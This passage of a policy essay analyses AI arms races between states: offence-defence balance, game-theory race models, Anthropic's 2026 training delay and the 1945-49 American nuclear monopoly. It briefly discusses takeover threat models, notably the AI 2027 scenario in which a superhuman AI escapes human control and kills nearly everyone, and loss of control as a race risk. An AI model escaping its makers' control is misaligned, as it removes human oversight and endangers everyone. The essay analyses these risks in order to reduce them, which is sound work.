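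The last row of the table suggests that his condition is sometimes too strict. In that row, the attacker finds every flaw and the defender misses one in a thousand, yet the chance of a breach is only 5%. Once a defender has fixed nearly everything, the attacker gains very little from better AI because hardly anything is left to find. A state could be well behind its rival in AI and still be safe, provided that its own AI was good enough to find and fix nearly every flaw.

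To get around such a defence, the leader would need AI that finds kinds of weakness the defender's AI cannot recognise, or it would have to attack something that nobody can defend completely, such as a ship under missile fire. Superintelligence might do either. But where defences can be nearly complete, the laggard can protect itself without matching the leader, as long as it reaches the safe level before the leader attacks.

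### Six centuries of war deaths

History is another reason to doubt that AI will give attackers a huge advantage. Between 1400 and 2013, armies went from swords and horses to tanks and nuclear missiles, yet the share of people who died in war each year rose and fell with almost no long-run trend. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any visible rise in biological attacks.

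One possible explanation is that attackers also have to defend. A conqueror has to hold the land they seize, and a hacker has to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attacking easier also puts the attacker's gains at risk. If AI follows the same pattern, it could transform economies and armies without allowing one state to overrun the rest.

However, deaths are a poor measure of the offence-defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as a ratio of costs. That ratio can change greatly while the death rate stays the same, because deaths also depend on how much governments will sacrifice before giving up. Defence had a strong advantage in the First World War, which still killed millions of people.

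*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* helps explain why the connection is so loose. In its model, two states decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace cheaply. When offence has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. The worst case is a moderate advantage for offence, in which states need large armies to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails. A shift towards defence could therefore make both states worse off if it only took them from a large offensive advantage to a moderate one.

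People also adapt to the balance between attack and defence, which can make it look more stable than it is. Companies put valuable things online because they can mostly protect them. In the Second World War, codebreakers tried to read messages encrypted with the German Enigma machine, and nobody could be sure whether they would succeed. Today anyone can download encryption that, as far as experts know, no government can break directly. Without that large and lasting shift towards defence, much less of the economy would have moved online.

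A flat average can also hide large swings. The yearly death rate from war has varied roughly a hundredfold, and a country destroyed by invasion in a bad period gains nothing when the rate later falls. A single swing might give an authoritarian state a lasting advantage if it could use that swing to stop its rivals from ever recovering.

### Making defence easier on purpose

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people can influence whether technology favours attack or defence. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls on inventors to concentrate on technology that protects people without giving more power to a central authority. He argues that democratic and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy. Where it is hard, he expects general conflict until the strongest take charge.

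Buterin (2025) applied this idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a superhuman AI escapes human control and kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. In *My response to AI 2027*, he objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He estimates that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, rapid infection tests threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and filters in buildings.

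The AI in that scenario disobeys its makers, but an air filter works just as well against a disease that a government releases on purpose. Buterin also argues that the defences do not have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would even partly fail would discourage an attacker that already has a strong position to lose. Against propaganda, he proposes giving people personal AIs that are loyal to them and can warn them about manipulation. A persuader with superintelligence would then face a person assisted by an AI only slightly weaker than the persuader's.

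Buterin and Amodei agree that defence fails if one side gets very far ahead, but they recommend nearly opposite policies. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that an autocracy does not get ahead. Buterin wants AI to spread widely so that nobody does, and he thinks an American race to beat China increases the danger. The better policy depends on who would otherwise lead, because spreading the technology helps China catch up if democracies would be ahead, but helps everyone else defend themselves if China would be.

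Filters and secure software also threaten nobody, so a country can install them without alarming its neighbours. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a single dominant AI would be dangerous but doubts that protective technology can always replace force. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would be impractical.

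Kokotajlo also fears that a defender six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI might sabotage the defender's preparations or think of a plan the defender had missed. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on coups, replied that a six-month delay seems acceptable when large physical projects take years. His point is convincing for drone armies, which need factories, but less so for cyberattacks, because an AI could use a flaw the day it found it.

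Slow construction also holds back defenders, and they may not start in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, asked in the same discussion why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage. Buterin himself says the most compelling objection to his plan was the lack of time: the world might have half a century to build defences, or three years until human-level AI and three more until superintelligence.

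If more drastic action proved necessary, he would want to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. A government that hoped to gain a lasting advantage would have little reason to accept such chips.

### Secure states with captive populations

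A balance between states protects governments but not necessarily the people they rule. In the stand-off between autocratic blocs that Amodei fears, each government's foreign rivals have powerful AI, but its own people have no AI to help them resist. In the terms of the worked example, the government would find nearly every weakness in its domestic opponents' plans, and they would find almost none of its moves against them.

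Strong defences could even make these governments more secure. Sensors and mines that keep out an invader would also keep out an army that came to free the population, and better cyberdefence would make it harder for foreigners to help dissidents. The kind of personal AI Buterin proposes could reduce the imbalance, but a dictator could ban it or replace it with one loyal to the state.

Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China and in other autocracies that import Chinese surveillance technology. Democracies might remain independent for decades while more and more people elsewhere live under governments they cannot remove. He wants the world to treat the worst uses of AI for surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. That rule would be hard to enforce against a government that neither its own people nor any foreign army could defeat.

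## Game theory models of two states racing

Amodei wants democracies to guard their lead in AI, while Buterin wants them to let the technology spread. Which policy is better depends partly on how a rival government would respond. Game theory is a way to work out that response from assumptions about what each government wants. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as when two states both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

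In all the race models, a state can develop AI faster by taking fewer precautions, but this raises the risk of a disaster, such as losing control of the AI, that would harm both sides.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that later writers still start from. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

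A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds an AI that works, 1 − *e* if its rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is roughly the view of someone who expects the winner to dominate the loser forever.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the front-runner is ahead by *D*. If the front-runner chooses safety *s*, the laggard has two options:

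- It can let the front-runner win. The AI works with probability *s*, and the laggard then gets 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average.
- It can overtake by being less careful. To make up the gap, it has to set its own safety just below *s* − *D*, so this option is worth almost *s* − *D*.

The laggard stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The front-runner wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* ≥ *e*. This matches the paper's formula.

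With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the front-runner's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. In the second case, waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the laggard, and overtaking is worth almost the same. If the front-runner raised its safety to 0.5, waiting would be worth 0.25 and overtaking almost 0.3, so the laggard would overtake.

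These percentages depend on the assumptions that safety and speed trade off one for one and that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more believable, with a larger lead allowing more caution and more enmity allowing less.

Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the laggard's. The more the laggard fears losing to the front-runner, the less careful the front-runner can be. If the United States leads, China's enmity is what matters, and Washington could be more cautious if it persuaded Beijing that an American victory would be tolerable. This supports Patell and Guest's interest in reassurance. If China led, the safety of Chinese AI would likewise depend on how much Americans feared losing to China.

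Knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team has a strong reason to cut corners if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind, but only an average reason if it knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capabilities. The danger falls if skill matters more than corner-cutting. When capabilities range from 0 to 2, the figures in the bottom row drop to 42% and 23%. More competitors usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 67% at the bottom left rises to 83%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models companies that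 divide their resources between speed and safety, also finds more danger when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies. Past a critical market size, the companies race even though reaching powerful AI has a negative expected value for them.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, so the table doesn't show that states should hide their progress. Their model also leaves out war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win.

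### Racing or pausing

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each either pause work on superintelligence, with a safety level of 1, or race, with a safety level of 0.85. This is more realistic than having governments choose an exact safety level, such as 0.4. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. That makes it a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured the risk.

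Four other quantities decide what the states do:

- The capability gap is the front-runner's lead, on the same scale as safety.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − *W*. If *W* = 1, the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, is what both states lose in a catastrophe. If *C* = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
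- Uncertainty is how loosely winning depends on being ahead. At the low level of 0.1, a lead of 0.2 gives the front-runner an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

The cost *C* is the main change from the older model, in which a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. In this model, a disaster can be many times worse than losing, which gives even bitter enemies a reason to stop.

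Take two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and low uncertainty. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time, and 85% of those wins are safe, so it can expect 0.69 minus 0.12 times *C*. Breaking the pause is worthwhile only if *C* is below about 1.6. Similar comparisons for each state's other choices produce four possible situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

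- In Preemption, both states race.
- In Trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the values of *C* that lead to each world, again with low uncertainty:

| Front-runner's lead | *W* | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
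|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| None | 0.7 | Below 0.8 | Never | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | Below 0.6 | 0.6 to 2.2 | Never | Above 2.2 |

When *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the prospect of a less severe catastrophe is enough to stop states racing. Two equal states that think a catastrophe would be as bad as a safe win would be good (*C* = 1) will race if *W* = 1, but can keep to a pause if *W* = 0.7 and they trust each other. Once *W* is below about 0.39, a pause between equals can hold even if *C* = 0.

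With a lead of 0.2 and the same *C* of 1, the front-runner pauses at the lower *W*, but the laggard still races, and its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. People who oppose a one-sided American pause worry about this outcome. The laggard also pauses only if *W* is about 0.44 or less.

Uncertainty can matter even more than *W*. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, two equal states with *W* = 1 can keep to a pause once *C* reaches 0.8, and both will pause regardless once *C* reaches 2.2. Greater uncertainty makes extra speed less likely to decide who wins, so speed is worth less to each state.

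The word "pause" is misleading here because even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and collects the full prize. A state that is 0.2 behind and agrees to pause accepts an 88% chance of losing. The model's pause is a slow and perfectly safe race, so the results may not apply to a ban that leaves both states without superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see *C* as high. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, signed by more than 30,000 people, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year. This shows that concern has grown, but much of their evidence comes from researchers and American opinion polls. Leaders can also come to think *W* is higher, as President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, suggests.

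### Whether it pays to race alone

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. In a trust dilemma, a state does better by racing if its rival races and by holding back if its rival holds back. Two states that sign a treaty therefore both have a reason to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in a trust dilemma each only needs to be convinced that the other is complying.

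Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and show that this makes the race more dangerous. A rival would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army if it escaped control. The few people who controlled the AI could also seize power in their own country.

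They illustrate the dilemma with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine, so even poor inspections could give it enough confidence to hold back.

The conclusion is very sensitive to the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9.5, a state would have to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would help. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay, sensibly lets readers use sliders to enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe and other quantities.

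Some of Katzke and Futerman's reasons for a low number apply less well to an authoritarian state. A dictator has no liberal democracy to lose, and one who expects to control the AI may see concentrated power as a benefit. Forethought's warning about secret loyalties gives the dictator a weaker reason for caution. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states want security more than expansion. A government that wanted to dominate others would value racing alone more highly. If one state would race whatever its rival did, the other state's best reply in this game would be to race too, even if it would much prefer to trust its rival.

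*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, leaves open which game the states are playing. In its model, the first state to build powerful AI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If either state accelerates, the added danger reduces both states' payoffs by *c*. Two cautious states are equally likely to be first, but a cautious state facing an accelerating one has a chance *x* of being first, where *x* is below 0.5.

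A state that accelerates alone improves its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*. Being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 15. A state that accelerates alone gains 24 (0.3 × 80) and loses 15, so both states accelerate. If better defences raised the loser's payoff to 60, the gain would be only 12, and two states that trusted each other could remain cautious.

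Two states that did not trust each other would still race. In this model, one accelerating state is enough to expose both states to the full danger, so the second adds none by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might make a catastrophe more likely. If so, a state would have some reason to hold back even when its rival did not.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a more pessimistic result. In its simplest model, the United States and China sabotage each other even though both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Adding the possibility of "wonder weapons" makes the competition worse, but cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

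### Income and deadlines

Real governments can change their minds as a race goes on. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a series of rounds in which powerful AI may or may not arrive. Until it does, each state earns something from the ordinary AI it already has. If *p* is the chance that powerful AI does not arrive in a given round, and each state sticks to one strategy, mutual caution is stable when

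(1 − *p*)/*p* × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *g*

Here *g* is how much more a state earns per round when both are cautious than it would by accelerating alone.

In the example with *B* at 20, the part in square brackets is 24 − 15 = 9. With an even chance of powerful AI arriving each round, caution is stable only if it earns a state more than 9 extra per round. With a 10% chance, anything above 1 is enough. Abraham and colleagues conclude that states find it easier to cooperate when they think powerful AI is a long way off.

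However, a long wait for powerful AI helps cooperation only if caution is more profitable in the meantime. It can hurt cooperation if accelerating earns more, and customers may well pay more for the AI that improves fastest. Suppose accelerating alone earns 2 more per round, and the shared cost of danger is 30. If powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, fear of disaster keeps both states cautious. If the chance is 10%, the immediate extra income outweighs the more distant disaster, and caution breaks down.

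States can also use threats to deter each other from racing. In one version of the model, both remain cautious until one accelerates, and then both race permanently. If powerful AI is far enough away, this threat works whenever both states do better under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration. But the game ends when someone builds powerful AI, so the threat does little to deter a government that expects to win before its rival notices. Cooperation is hard to enforce when states believe that the race will be short and its result permanent.

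Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on controls built into AI chips, look at an agreement that already exists. The chips would prove how their owners were using them, and a state that discovered cheating would start to race as well. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Winning a race is worth *U*, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the cheat would win a race that did not, the agreement is stable as long as

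*U* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for *U* and 10% for *d*. With these values, cheating is worthwhile only if a state has a better than 74% chance of winning. They think the chips could expose cheating early enough to keep a cheating state's chances below that. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance is enough, and the state would need only a small head start. So the same inspections might deter governments that expect a modest prize but not those that expect to rule the world.

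### The prize is an assumption

In each of these models, the value of a lasting advantage is an assumed number, written as *e* in the first model, *W* in the second, *A* − *B* in the RAND model and *U* in the model of chip controls. Katzke and Futerman explicitly assume a decisive advantage. None of the calculations tests whether an AI could find submarines or whether a laggard could catch up. The calculations show how states would behave if they believed a lasting advantage was worth a given amount, so they cannot be evidence that such an advantage exists.

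The evidence for *W* has to come from outside the model, and the five-step chain can be used to turn it into an estimate. Suppose a state has lost the race and the winner's lead lasts. If each of steps 3 to 5, from gaining military power to making the result irreversible, has an 80% chance, the chance of permanent subjection is about 51%. If a subjected state loses the full value of winning, and a state that loses the race but avoids subjection loses a tenth of it, *W* is about 0.56.

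If nuclear weapons and other defences cut the chance of step 4 from 80% to 20%, the chance of subjection falls to 13% and *W* falls to about 0.22. The smaller *W* reduces the pressure to race, so in the model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states with low uncertainty could keep to a pause even with *C* at 0.

Making defeat less harmful can also tempt a state to cheat on an agreement. Aarne and Petrie treat losing to a rival state as no better than extinction, though they admit that most governments would disagree. Suppose the value of winning, *U*, is 1.5, keeping the agreement is worth 1, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a state that cheats has a 70% chance of winning. If losing is worth 0, cheating is worth 0.95, which is less than keeping the agreement. If losing is worth 0.5, cheating is worth 1.08. But defences that protect the loser also leave the winner with less to gain.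 If they reduce *U* to 1.2 as well, cheating is worth only 0.89. Good defences on both sides therefore make an agreement more stable if they reduce the value of winning enough.

Governments act on what they believe *W* to be, and they may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that the mere possibility of world domination could set off an arms race. Leaders who doubt a sound deterrent will race as though it had failed, while a government that trusts a weak one may take too little notice of a rival's progress. Evidence about defences could make either mistake less likely, but only if both governments find it convincing.

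### A front-runner that slowed down

In 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, deliberately slowed its model development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons, which were to improve alignment and to better secure the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to steal to copy it. No particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from teams that make its models more capable, many of them to work on alignment, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier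 Claude model pretraining to January*.

Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China.

The delay may not reduce the company's lead by much, though. One training run will start six weeks late, but the company can keep doing research with its existing models in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, make the same point about a related proposal, under which companies would wait before using each new model for AI research. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, they find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has promised would delay it by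 37 days.

If Anthropic's research continues at nearly the same pace during the training delay, the company loses little of its lead but also gains little extra time before dangerous AI arrives. The six weeks could still be useful if the company completes security work it would otherwise have skipped. Better security also protects the lead by making the model harder for a rival to steal. The race models omit this benefit because every precaution in them is a loss of speed.

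The case only loosely matches the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic's closest rivals are American companies, and the gap between them is so small that, under the model, Anthropic would show little caution unless enmity between the companies was low. Enmity may be low, since Anthropic may consider a win by another American company much less bad than a win by the Chinese government. But Anthropic also has a reputation for safety to maintain, a reason to slow down that the model leaves out. One company's decision is not enough to show which explanation is right, and it is weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought its independence was at stake.

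In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, an article for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed to make AI safe. Amodei thinks AI can be built safely and opposes a full pause because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland expects making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with Beijing. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

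## What the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 shows

The race models take the value of winning as given. In one historical case, a state won a race for a revolutionary weapon and then held it alone. The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union's test in August 1949. During those four years, the United States neither broke the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe nor stopped Moscow from getting the bomb.

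### Few bombs and fewer bombers

For most of the period the American arsenal was tiny. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993):

| Year | American warheads | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
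| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. One device the United States tested in 1954 yielded 15 megatons, more than three times the yield of the whole 1949 arsenal. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher warhead numbers, from 6 in 1945 to 235 in 1949, but they also rise slowly at first and then rapidly.

Delivering the bombs was also difficult. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, according to Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of how Moscow dealt with the monopoly. Jacob Battle counts just 22 available in 1947. The aircraft could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could prepare two a day, so readying that year's 50 bombs would have taken almost a month. When General Curtis LeMay took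 over the bomber force late in 1948, he ordered a practice attack. No crew hit its target, and the typical miss was nearly two miles, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy the target.

The Soviet Union could also retaliate without nuclear weapons. It had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers could muster about ten in Europe. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun the continent in about six months, and some thought it would need only two. According to the historian David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, a committee set up by the American military chiefs concluded in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country. The war plan that followed assumed that the Allies would lose Western Europe, bomb the Soviet Union from a distance and then fight their way back, much as they had in 1944. The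 threat to Western Europe helped to deter the United States from attacking the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb.

### How Moscow caught up

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. In July 1948 the CIA put the most probable date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at mid-1950. It repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, as Steury describes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). The test came almost four years before the CIA's most probable date and about ten months before its earliest. Even so, Holloway notes that the Soviet government had wanted it 20 months sooner.

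The CIA had evidence that should have changed its mind. Early in 1947 a source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was extracting uranium metal, and the shipments implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided this was impossible because pre-war geological surveys showed too little uranium ore in Soviet territory. But the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

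Espionage also helped the Soviets. Lynceans, a site on the history of technology, notes that their first bomb had a yield of about 22 kilotons and may have been very similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists learned from stolen information which design would work, but they still had to find the ore, build the reactors and make the plutonium. *Stalin and the Bomb*, a 1994 history, estimates that they could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying. If so, spying saved them two or three years, and perfect American security would have prolonged the monopoly but not made it permanent. Steury adds that the Soviets had German scientists, information the Americans had published, and the knowledge that a bomb was possible, which no secrecy could have kept from them after Hiroshima.

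### What the monopoly achieved

In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear work and send inspectors into every country, and no state could veto penalties for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Moscow wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and the talks failed. The plan would have required the Soviets to stop their programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. A state with a monopoly that makes such an offer has to persuade its rival that it will keep its promise later, when nobody can force it to.

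Holloway thinks the American bomb made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, because compromise might look like weakness. The Americans had hoped for concessions at a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, but the Soviet side was more stubborn than before. Moscow tightened its control in Eastern Europe, where the Red Army was already in place, and Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

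Elsewhere Stalin was cautious. He dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan when President Truman refused, withdrew troops from Iran in 1946 after a short delay, and stopped pressing Turkey for control of its straits. He also held back the French and Italian Communists until 1947. This suggests that the monopoly did more to discourage new Soviet moves than to reverse old ones, though Stalin had other reasons for caution, including the damage the war had done to his country.

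The hardest test came in June 1948, when the Soviets cut the land routes to the western half of Berlin. Only the Americans had the bomb at the time, which shows that a monopoly does not prevent every challenge. But the Soviets left the air routes open and did not even jam Western radar, though jamming would have badly hampered the airlift that was feeding the city. Soviet officials went on helping to manage the air traffic and allowed a good deal of trade with the surrounding zone. In May 1949 they ended the blockade without having stopped the creation of a West German state.

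Avey attributes part of this restraint to fear of the bomb. Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs frightened only people with weak nerves, but privately he worried that a few could destroy Moscow. Avey admits there is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders said about nuclear weapons when making decisions about Berlin, so he relies on their general views and on how well their behaviour fits those views.

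The one deliberate American signal seems to have had no effect. In July 1948 Truman sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, none of them equipped to carry atomic bombs. Soviet intelligence probably knew this, and Soviet leaders had already assumed that a war would be nuclear. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, reject the idea that a larger nuclear force always gives a state an advantage in making demands. They think the nuclear balance can matter when the threat is unexpected or the other side did not know about the weapons. Powerful AI might fit that exception better than the bomb did in 1948, because its owner could have abilities that rivals had never considered. But a government that reveals such an ability to frighten a rival also helps the rival prepare for it.

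### Calls for war or an ultimatum

Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly before it ended. The best known was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War. Soon after the Second World War, he proposed that the United States lead an alliance that would grow into a world government and press the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet government refused after being given time to consider, he thought war would be justified, and that "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find."

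Perkins (1994) separates two positions that people have attributed to Russell: that the West should attack, and that it should attack unless Moscow accepted international controls. Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* that Russell held only the second and meant the threat to prevent a war. The two positions differ, but issuing an ultimatum is close to proposing an attack if the person issuing it expects a refusal. In a letter of May 1948, quoted in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852*, Russell wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, and that war would be worth the harm.

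Albert Einstein agreed with Russell that world government was needed but disagreed with threatening the Soviets. He would have invited them to join, gone ahead without them if they refused, and kept trying to bring them in.

John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory, was blunter than Russell. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quotes him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He reportedly said this in 1950, when the Soviets already had atomic bombs, but very few. This argument for a preventive attack works only if war is certain to come, and war with the Soviet Union was not certain.

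The government never adopted either proposal. In September 1948 Truman approved a policy that the country must be ready to use atomic weapons, but he told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to make that decision again. Few senior officials expected the Soviets to start a war on purpose. NSC 68, a secret review of strategy completed in April 1950, considered a preventive attack and rejected it. It argued that bombing alone probably would not make Moscow surrender, that Soviet forces would probably still be able to seize most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

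The CIA's mistaken forecast may have helped to keep the peace. The American government expected its monopoly to last until 1953, so it had less reason to hurry than if it had known the monopoly would end in 1949. If the CIA had predicted the correct date, Russell's ultimatum might have found more supporters in Washington, although the shortage of bombs would have been just as severe.

### Where AI differs from the bomb

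American and British weather aircraft caught airborne evidence of the Soviet test on paper filters. This was lucky, since the American detection network had been running routinely only since that spring, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet leaders did not know about the network and had hoped to keep the test secret to avoid giving Washington a reason to speed up, as *JOE-1* (2009) explains. The Modern War Institute doubts that AI will have any equivalent of those filters. A government might not know when a rival reached superintelligence, or when the rival's AI began to speed up its own development. The Soviet bomb programme was also hard to track before the test, and the CIA misjudged its progress even with the calcium figures. Governments could be as uncertain about a rival's AI as Washington was about the Soviet bomb in 1947, without a detectable test to settle the question.

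Theft could save a state that is behind in AI more work than it saved the Soviet Union. Soviet spies could steal a bomb's design, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium. A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately, given enough chips. However, a stolen model might not stay useful for nearly as long as a stolen bomb design did. A bomb from 1945 could still destroy a city in 1960, however many better ones the other side had built. A three-year-old AI may be much worse than the newest one at finding software flaws or planning a campaign. The Soviets could be secure with second-best weapons, so they had to catch up only once, while a state behind in AI might have to do so repeatedly.

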